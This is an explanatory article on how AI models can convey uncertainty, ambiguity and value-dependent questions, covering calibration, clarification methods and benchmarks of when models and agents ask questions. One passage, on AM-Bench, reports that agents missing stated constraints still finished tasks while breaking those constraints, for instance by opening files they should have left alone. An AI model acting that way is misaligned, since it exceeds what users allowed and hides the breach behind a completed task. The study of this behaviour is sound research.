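# How AI models can express ambiguity, expert disagreement and uncertainty about values

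## What a single probability leaves out

Uncertainty communication means telling an audience how far it can rely on a claim, and why. Doctors do it when they give a prognosis, lawyers when they assess a case, and weather services when they forecast rain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many of the questions that people used to bring only to professionals, so they also need to convey how certain their answers are. A common way to convey certainty is to give a single probability, such as "70% likely".

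A probability is compact, and later events can show whether a source's probabilities are reliable. But very different situations can produce the same number. A figure of 50% may come from a well-understood random process, a shortage of data, disagreement among experts, a vague question or even a personal choice. Someone who hears only the number cannot tell which of these produced it, and so cannot tell what to do next.

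### Calibration and the Brier score

A source is calibrated if the statements it makes with x% confidence turn out true about x% of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 70% confidence in each answer. It is calibrated at that level if about 70 answers are right, overconfident if only 50 are, and underconfident if 90 are. One answer cannot show whether the model is calibrated, because 70% confidence is compatible with the answer being right or wrong.

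Researchers use the Brier score to grade answers one at a time. They count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the result. Lower scores are better. At 70% confidence, a right answer scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a wrong one scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The calibrated model with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones averages 0.21. A model that assigns 50% to every answer scores 0.25, however many it gets right.

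The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The squared error has this property. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely, and who reports some probability q, can expect a score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². That expression is smallest when q = 0.7. Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. (Brier's own formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the values of the version now usual for yes-or-no questions.)

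Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be unhelpful. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. On today's version of Brier's scale, where lower is better, that forecaster scores 0.21, while the ten actual forecasts in the example score about 0.10.

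In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) show that a model can also be calibrated while ignoring the evidence it has. For example, a model might find the right diagnosis half the time from a patient's history alone, and 90% of the time once it also has blood tests. If both situations are equally common and the model states 70% confidence in each, it is calibrated, because 70% of its diagnoses are right. But a doctor can't tell from that figure that the blood test is worth ordering.

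Models vary widely on these measures. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, since overtaken by newer ones, and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Picking one of the four options at random and giving it a 25% probability would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

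Errors are larger on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% each time. The probabilities still carried some information, because a problem the model solved had received a higher probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The study doesn't show how well the model estimates probabilities below 50%, because it included only problems the model rated at 50% or higher.

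### Five answers of 50%

Better calibration would correct errors like these, but it would not help a listener tell apart the following cases, all of which a speaker might report as "50%".

For a fair coin, a 50% probability of heads is a complete answer. The odds are well understood and no further study would improve on them, so the listener can take a bet that pays better than even money and refuse one that pays worse.

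Now suppose a patient asks whether a new drug will work, and the 50% comes from one trial in which 10 of 20 patients improved. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. If 1,000 of 2,000 patients had improved, the range would be about 48% to 52%. The best single guess is the same in both trials, but after the small trial the patient has reason to look for more evidence, or to ask whether the decision can wait.

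In 1961, Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* illustrated this difference with a thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. People typically have no preference between betting on red and betting on black in either urn, as if each colour had a 50% chance in both. Yet most would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. Ellsberg based this on informal questioning, not a controlled experiment, but he found that people who had seen two red and two black balls drawn from the unknown urn were still reluctant to bet on it, though somewhat less so.

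If 50% meant the same thing for both urns, there would be no reason to prefer one. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, list three things that a probability does not show: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how far new information would move the estimate. These can vary independently. The drug and the coin differ most clearly in the third. One large trial could move the drug's 50% to 35% or 65%, but no new information could move the coin's 50% that far.

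Experts can reach different conclusions from much the same evidence. If half the specialists on a question are sure the answer is yes and half are sure it is no, averaging their views gives 50%, a probability that none of them believes. The listener needs to learn why they disagree. Perhaps one group distrusts a data set that the other relies on, which an outsider may be able to look into.

A milder version arose in spring 2011, when American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the CIA team leader put the chance as high as 95%, the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%, most people seemed to be at about 80%, and a few were at 40% or even 30%. President Obama concluded that the odds were about 50/50. That figure was lower than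 most of the estimates he had heard, and it left out the reasons behind them. Much of the evidence also fitted other explanations, such as the compound belonging to a drug dealer or a rich recluse, and advisers could reasonably weigh those differently.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president should not have received a range, because they argue that a range always implies one number when choosing between actions. Someone who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible, for example, should act on 60%. Decision theorists disagree about whether every uncertainty reduces to a probability in this way. But even Friedman and Zeckhauser want a separate statement of how much the estimate might shift, because a decision maker cannot tell from the best guess alone whether to act now or gather more intelligence.

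A question can be ambiguous, with a different answer for each reasonable reading, even when there is no doubt about the facts. Suppose someone asks, "Is the bank safe?" when the financial institution is sound and the river bank is crumbling. A reply of "50%" would hide the fact that the answer is known under each reading. The person who asked can resolve the ambiguity by saying which bank they meant. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) separates uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is fixed. In its experiments, the probabilities that language models of the time assigned to their answers were somewhat useful for gauging uncertainty about the answer but could not detect uncertainty about the meaning.

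Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, use a similar example, "Where is the bank?", and point out that a model may confidently answer one reading while overlooking the other. They argue that the model's confidence should reflect the uncertainty about which meaning was intended. A lower probability would be better than false certainty, but the listener would still have to guess that the wording was the problem.

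In the last case, a woman with early breast cancer may be able to choose between removal of the breast and removal of the tumour alone. Survival is equivalent, but the operations differ in the risk that the cancer returns and in what happens to her body. One woman may want to keep that risk as low as she can, while another with a similar tumour may care more about keeping her breast. The remaining uncertainty is value uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what matters or how much, and the patient resolves it by deciding what matters to her. If she asks her doctor which operation is better and the doctor answers "fifty-fifty", the number is not really a probability. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* (2007) uses its title phrase for treatments that involve significant tradeoffs in the quality or length of life, where the decision ought to follow an informed patient's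 own values.

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, criticises the widespread assumption that science alone can identify the right treatment. It adds that when doctors misjudge what a patient wants, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. Interpretive uncertainty, which remains when people can legitimately understand a situation in more than one way, is also hard to settle with more data.

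The Brier score doesn't distinguish these cases. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 whenever there is an outcome to check. A grader would have to pick a reading of the question about the bank before scoring it, and no later event could show that 50% was right or wrong for the choice of operation.

People also sometimes give a number without meaning it as a probability. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, attribute the surplus of 50% answers in some surveys to the everyday use of "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested this by asking 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each figure was a good estimate or they did not know. Respondents were more likely to say they did not know when their answer was 50%. The "don't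 know" figures were also less closely related to age and illness, so they carried less information about actual risk.

A similar pattern appears on multiple-choice tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. High-performing models tended to give 25% as their probability of being right, which is the rate for blind guessing among four options, but they were right considerably more often.

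### Facts, numbers and science

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, offer a framework for sorting out what a speaker is uncertain about. It covers uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, which someone could at least in principle remove, and leaves aside the pure chance of events that have not happened yet. The title names the three objects of uncertainty. A fact is something with distinct possible answers, such as who committed a crime. A number is a quantity, such as how many tigers live in India. Science here means hypotheses and models of how the world works, such as whether a chemical causes cancer.

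A coin that someone has flipped and covered can illustrate all three. Whether it shows heads is a question of fact, and the probability that it does is one half. That number is itself slightly uncertain, because a coin that starts heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time. The number also depends on a model, which here is the assumption that the coin is ordinary. If it came from a trickster, it might have two heads.

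The framework also separates two levels of uncertainty, direct and indirect. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and a speaker can often express it as a probability or a range. For example, a 2014 survey estimated that India had between 1,945 and 2,491 tigers. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence behind the claim, and speakers usually express it through caveats or a grade.

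A criminal trial shows how the levels come apart. Suppose DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect, that one unrelated person in 10 million would match by chance, and that 10 million other people could equally well have committed the crime. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

odds of guilt after the test = (chance of a match if guilty ÷ chance of a match if innocent) × odds of guilt before the test

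Before the test, the odds that the suspect is guilty are 1 to 10 million. A guilty person is sure to match and an innocent person has a one in 10 million chance of matching, so a match multiplies the odds by 10 million and makes them even. This is because the possible culprits include one guilty person who matches and, on average, one innocent person who matches by chance. Reading "one in 10 million" as the chance that the suspect is innocent is a known error called the prosecutor's fallacy.

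The resulting 50% measures direct uncertainty about guilt. It leaves out doubts about whether the laboratory drew its "one in 10 million" from a large and relevant database, and whether someone contaminated the sample. A defence lawyer would raise these indirect uncertainties in cross-examination.

Confusing the levels misleads people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link to cancer equally strong for both. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that the label doesn't indicate the size of the danger, and that the public has often misunderstood it.

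The framework fits the coin and the drug trial well. It treats expert disagreement as one of several sources of uncertainty, and leaves open whether audiences respond to it differently than they do to, say, difficulty in measurement. It was not built for the two remaining cases. It requires a speaker to define the thing in question, down to what counts as a tiger, but treats this as a step to complete before stating any uncertainty. It covers uncertainty about facts, numbers and scientific hypotheses, and what a patient should value is none of these.

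### Risk, uncertainty and the two meanings of "ambiguity"

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. For example, an insurer that covers thousands of houses against fire faces risk, while a business owner with an untried product faces uncertainty.

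Knight thought his distinction between risk and uncertainty had no practical effect on a person dealing with a single case, who would treat a hunch like any other probability. Ellsberg's urns are evidence against this, since people would pay noticeably less to draw from the urn with the unknown mixture. Knight's distinction also differs from the one between direct and indirect uncertainty, because a scientist can put a number on a poorly measured quantity and still doubt the evidence behind that number.

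Ellsberg called what troubled people about the unknown urn "ambiguity". He meant a quality of the information about how likely an event is, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of that information. Decision theorists adopted the term, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) recount in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. It covers both the small drug trial and the divided experts, since limited evidence and conflicting opinions each make an estimate less trustworthy.

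Researchers who study language also use "ambiguity" for a sentence with several readings, as Nikas and colleagues do in their bank example. The two senses call for different responses. An assistant instructed to "point out ambiguity" could correctly respond either by warning that the data are thin or by asking what the question means. From here on, "ambiguity" has only the linguistic sense, and "unknown probability" means that the evidence does not fix one probability.

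## Finding the source of the uncertainty and deciding whether to ask back

The different cases that a speaker might report as "50%" call for different responses, so a good first step is to ask what would settle the question. It helps to check the possibilities in this order:

1. A clarification. The question has several reasonable readings, and the answer becomes clear, or at least easier to find, once the asker picks one.
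2. A missing fact. Someone already has the fact, or can get it from a test, a document or a search.
3. More research. Nobody has the answer yet, so for now the speaker can only describe how thin the evidence is, for example by giving a range of probabilities.
4. Nothing factual. What remains depends on the asker's values, or on how people choose to understand a situation.

Pure chance, as in the toss of a fair coin, falls outside the list because there is nothing left to find out.

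Many questions need more than one of these steps. Suppose a woman asks, "Is it safe to fly while pregnant?" She may want to know whether flying could harm the pregnancy or whether the airline will let her board. If she means the pregnancy, the answer depends on how far along she is and whether she has any complications, which she can tell the model. If she does have a complication, there may be little research on it. Even with a good estimate of the risk, she still has to decide whether the trip is worth it. The model should first settle what she is asking, because that determines which facts matter.

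Expert disagreement isn't listed separately because it can have any of these causes. Two specialists may disagree because they understood the question differently, saw different test results, drew different conclusions from weak studies, or gave different weight to a side effect.

### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not do this job

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which no further learning could remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In a position paper, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that this division does not suit chatbots.

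One of their objections is that the definitions conflict. Suppose a program must estimate the probability of a "yes", and its training data leave only two candidates, 0% and 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure it by how much the candidates disagree, but close to zero for those who measure it by how many candidates are left. There is a similar dispute about aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data will leave some error even with unlimited data, but a curve would remove it, so whether the error is irreducible depends on whether one may change the model.

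Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite 2024 experiments that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many estimation methods, where 1 would mean that both estimates rank the cases identically. When the estimates are this similar, a model can rarely use them to choose between different responses.

In conversation, whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible) also depends on what the chatbot is going to do. The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. Given only those words, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because knowing more about films would not remove it. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the same uncertainty epistemic. If it decides not to ask, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again. The label therefore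 cannot help decide what the chatbot should do. "Epistemic" also covers both a fact that the user could supply in a word and a fact that nobody has discovered.

Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful for some purposes, such as choosing which examples to add to a model's training data. They also accept that a single number works better than an explanation for another program, which may only need to check whether confidence is above a threshold. For human users, they want models to work out what the user has left unsaid, ask about it where that helps, and explain any remaining uncertainty.

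### Measuring ambiguity by generating clarifications

A model can check for ambiguity by clarifying the question in several ways and seeing whether its answers change. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this into a measurement. One model writes a set of clarifications. Another answers each clarified question several times, and the frequencies of its answers serve as probabilities. The total spread of the answers then splits into two parts:

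total spread = disagreement between clarifications + average spread left after clarification

"Spread" here means entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose the two readings are equally likely. Suppose also that a model answers "Holloway" 90% of the time and "Johansson" 10% when told the question is about the 1967 film, and the reverse for the 2016 film. Over both readings, each name comes up half the time, so the total entropy is 1 bit. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so an average of 0.47 bits remains after clarification.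 The other 0.53 bits come from the ambiguity.

Now suppose the model has not learned either film's cast and splits its answers 50/50 whichever film the question specifies. The total spread is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from answers differing between clarifications. Looking up the cast would help this model, but asking the user which film they meant would not.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, on 200 questions from AmbigQA. This 2020 dataset contains search queries for which annotators recorded the possible readings and the answer to each. A randomly chosen ambiguous question received a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen clear one 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a measure of total spread, the figure was only 54.9%. When the researchers replaced the model's clarifications with the dataset's own, the figure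 rose from 71.7% to 89.8%, so a large part of the difficulty was thinking of the possible readings.

Comparing answers can also mislead, as Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations*. A model that has information only about the 2016 film may answer "Johansson" whatever the clarification, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Their method therefore generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and measures the spread over the distinct readings, without using answers. Averaged over three datasets, it ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 63.3% of the time, against 60.9% for the best method that compares answers, and it generated between 4 and 26 times less text. Its ranking was still not much better than guessing,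 which would be right 50% of the time.

Tang and colleagues think a model's response to an ambiguous question should depend on what the model knows, so two models may need to respond differently to the same question. In their method, the model lists every plausible answer and writes, for each one, a clarified question to which that answer would be correct. The model then answers the clarified questions afresh, and the method keeps only the answers that the model reliably gives again. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several do, it should ask which reading the user meant. For most of the models and datasets, this procedure chose the right action more often than simply telling the model to follow the same rule.

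Tang and colleagues' rule has a gap because it counts only the readings that a model can answer. If a model can recognize that there are two Jungle Book films but can give the cast of only one, it would give one name without a warning under this rule. Adding a few words to say which film the answer refers to would keep a user who meant the other one from being misled.

### What makes doctors disagree in HealthBench

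*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines whether different sources of uncertainty affect expert judgment differently. HealthBench tests how well language models answer health questions. To check its grading, physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then recorded whether the response met a given criterion. In the data, 186 physicians made 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

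Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases from the 711 conversations that physicians had labelled, in a separate exercise, by their source of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was unclear, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were about 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was "genuine medical ambiguity", meaning that medicine had no firm answer, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

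This fits the idea that clarifications and missing facts deserve attention first, but the labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. In the full data, the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts and differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Only two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases, and none judged the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether physicians had lasting differences of opinion or were inconsistent. No one tested whether adding the missing context improved agreement.

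More importantly, the physicians were grading a model's answers, not treating patients. Two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that a response was right to call the evidence weak, so the result does not show that doctors agree about unsettled medical questions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which 75.3% of pathologists' diagnoses were correct by the study's standard, but only 48% of those for borderline abnormalities were.

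### Ask, answer each reading, or state an assumption

When a question is ambiguous, a model can ask what the user means, answer each reading separately, or choose the most likely reading and say that it has done so. The best option depends on how likely each reading is, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble asking would cause.

Suppose a user mentions San José, and the context suggests an 80% chance that they mean the city in California and a 20% chance that they mean the capital of Costa Rica. Asking which one takes a minute of the user's time. If the user wants tomorrow's weather, the wrong forecast wastes two minutes. If they want a non-refundable flight, buying the wrong ticket is as bad as losing 500 minutes. The expected loss from assuming California without asking is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes for the forecast and the equivalent of 0.2 × 500 = 100 minutes for the flight.

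Stating the assumption helps if the user can act on it in time. Suppose a user who wanted the Costa Rican forecast notices the words "San José, California" nine times out of ten and spends a minute correcting the mistake. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.22 minutes. For the flight, it stays at 100 if the user learns of the assumption only after the purchase. Giving both forecasts adds a line that might take 0.1 minutes to read.

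| Response | Expected cost for the forecast (minutes) | Expected cost for the flight (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume California silently | 0.4 | 100 |
| Assume California and say so | 0.22 | 100 |
| Cover both cities | 0.1 | Not practical |
| Ask which city | 1 | 1 |

The best response is to give both forecasts, but to ask before buying the ticket. In general, asking beats a silent guess when

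chance that the guess is wrong × loss from a wrong guess > cost of asking

That holds for the flight when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 1 in 500, and for the forecast only when it exceeds one half.

Covering every interpretation becomes less attractive as their number grows. If each extra interpretation takes 0.1 minutes to read and a clarifying question takes one minute to answer, asking is faster once there are more than ten extra interpretations. *AQuA* (2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about images, follows this reasoning and reserves clarifying questions for highly ambiguous cases. In a test on 100 such cases, two small models trained on this approach answered 80% and 73% correctly after receiving a single clarifying hint.

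A model that lists several answers should also state the interpretation behind each one, as Saparina and Lapata have models do in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025). They contrast this with a bare list such as "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire", which leaves the user to work out which answer belongs to which interpretation.

The calculation for asking assumes that the question will get the missing information. If the model's question has only a 25% chance of revealing which city the user means, the expected time lost in the flight example is 1 + 0.75 × 100 = 76 minutes, not much better than guessing. Kirchhof and colleagues also note that users cannot always supply what is missing. Someone may be able to say what they want to know without knowing a medical detail that the answer depends on.

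### How often models ask

Ambiguous questions are common. AmbigQA found ambiguity in 56% of the test questions it examined from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts such questions by what the asker left open. "Who was the president?" omits the year, "Who played Annie?" omits which film version, and "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent or a single battle.

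Su and Cardie gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, they sought clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages. These figures probably overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on recognition.

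Telling a model to ask more often is not enough. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), models talked to a simulated user who had one particular reading in mind. GPT-5.4 usually answered at once, and on AmbigQA it made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. When it was told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, that average fell to 0.28, but the average conversation grew from 1.90 turns to 4.20. An average of 1.83 questions per conversation then repeated something the model had already asked or learned.

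Dutta and colleagues then wrote more detailed instructions based on common mistakes in 600 conversations. These raised the share of conversations with no wrong assumption, repetition or irrelevant question from 31.8% to 39.5%. The instruction to ask whenever there was ambiguity had lowered it to 24.6%. The test puts models that assume the most likely reading at a disadvantage, because the simulated users meant each reading equally often, including ones that few real users would intend.

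Asking matters more for agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) because a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong action. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how three models handled workplace tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, GPT-5.2 first asked on average 43% of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked 50% of the way through.

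Asking a question late can be reasonable, because some gaps become visible only once the work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five pieces of necessary information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description.

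Trinh and colleagues gave the agents a simulated colleague who would supply missing information if the agent asked for it specifically. With all the information up front, four leading models of early 2026 completed 67–91% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they completed 1–39%. The design makes this drop especially steep, because leaving even one gap unfilled was normally enough to fail a task.

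The benchmark also penalises excessive questions. It combines recall, the share of gaps that an agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions, four of them relevant, and found four of five gaps would have 80% recall and 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the database tasks, at 57.5%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward based on this score. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on, which suggests that models can learn when to ask.

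Agents seem least likely to ask about rules that the user never mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks in which the goal, context or constraints were made unclear or left out. The tests covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work about 77% of the time, as often as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. Users would see a completed task and might not notice that the agent had, for example, opened files it should have left alone.

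The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification. When information was unclear or missing, they asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that fully answering every request for clarification would have raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points where the constraints were missing. The second gain was smaller partly because agents seldom asked in those runs.

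Newer models still ask clarifying questions in a minority of cases. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, where users left out the most details, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked across the benchmark, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned requirements the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

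### Recognising that a fact is missing

Even when a question is clear, a model may need more information to answer it. The model should look for a missing fact if that fact could change the answer, and answer if it already has enough information. Li and colleagues, whose blood test example showed how a calibrated model can ignore its evidence, developed a training method called SuffiCE to help models make this choice.

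SuffiCE starts with problems with known answers and splits the evidence for each into pieces. A medical case might be split into a history, a physical examination, a scan and a biopsy. The model sees different combinations of these pieces and answers ten times for each combination. The share of correct answers becomes the target, so if seven of the ten are right, the target is 70%.

A trainable copy of the model then gets the same evidence and chooses between "A", for answering now, and "S", for seeking more information. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "A" relative to "S", before it writes any answer. Training moves this probability towards the target, so the copy learns to predict how often the original model would be right with that evidence.

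Li and colleagues show mathematically why the varied evidence matters. The average squared error in a model's confidence has two parts: the error in its average confidence on each problem, and the error in how its confidence changes as the evidence changes. In the blood-test example, the model stated 70% whether its real chance was 50% or 90%, so the first part is zero and the second is the average of (0.7 − 0.5)² and (0.7 − 0.9)², or 0.04. SuffiCE trains the model to reduce both parts.

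One test case concerns a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen who has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. With only the history, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, found the diagnosis in 20% of attempts. Adding an X-ray, which showed a blockage but not its cause, raised this to 40%, and adding a biopsy raised it to 100%. Before training, the model's confidence was at least 96% at every stage. After training, it was 50% with the history, 51% with the X-ray added, and 97% with the biopsy. The trained model was still too confident with only the history, but its confidence no longer suggested that the biopsy was unnecessary.

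A similar pattern appeared on trivia questions that require three linked facts. When given only the first two facts, the same model was right just 6% of the time. Its confidence was 71% before training and 16% after. The untrained model had become more confident with each added paragraph, even when it still could not work out the answer.

Across four models and three datasets (two medical, one trivia), SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the untrained models. Rescaling the untrained models' confidence also lowered the score, but SuffiCE's scores were 5–28% better than those from rescaling. Rescaling can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it cannot change which situations the model is more confident about.

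The benefits carried over only partly to new kinds of cases. After training on real hospital admissions, Qwen3.5-9B's Brier score on cases written for medical exams improved from 0.268 to 0.189. Training on exam cases worsened its score on hospital admissions from 0.124 to 0.167, although the model got better at ranking the cases it would get right above those it would get wrong. A hospital would need to check the method on its own patients before relying on the numbers.

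Li and colleagues also prepared the combinations of evidence in advance, so the models never had to choose which test to order or what to ask a patient. A low SuffiCE score indicates that the model is unlikely to answer correctly from the evidence it has. It does not show which fact is missing, or whether the patient could supply it, a laboratory could measure it or nobody yet knows it.

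## How people react to different kinds of stated uncertainty

Scientists, doctors and journalists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make their audience trust them less. In experiments the loss of trust is usually small, and it depends on the kind of uncertainty, the wording and what "trust" means. A reader may believe a claim less, think less of the experts behind it, or think less of whoever passed it on, and one of these can happen without the others.

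### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, four online and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Everyone saw a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only this estimate, a second also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

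Participants then rated their trust on scales from 1 to 7. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 respectively. Only the drops caused by the sentence were statistically significant.

The researchers then pooled the four online experiments. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

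| Compared with stating no uncertainty | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range lowered trust in the number slightly and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The verbal warning lowered both, and it lowered trust in the number more.

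The two messages differed in how much information they gave, as well as in whether they used numbers or words. The unemployment range showed an error of about 5% in either direction. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 30%, and a reader who imagined 30% had good reason to trust the figure less.

The second experiment varied the size of the uncertainty. Some of its 877 participants saw a range half or twice as wide as the original, and others read that the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, and only a small, uneven effect on trust. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without some context.

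In the third experiment, 1,200 people read one of eight versions of a news story about a fall in UK unemployment of 116,000. Adding the word "estimated" did not make the figure seem uncertain, but adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did, without a significant loss of trust in the number. Trust fell when the range replaced the best estimate and when the story gave the range as "±99,000".

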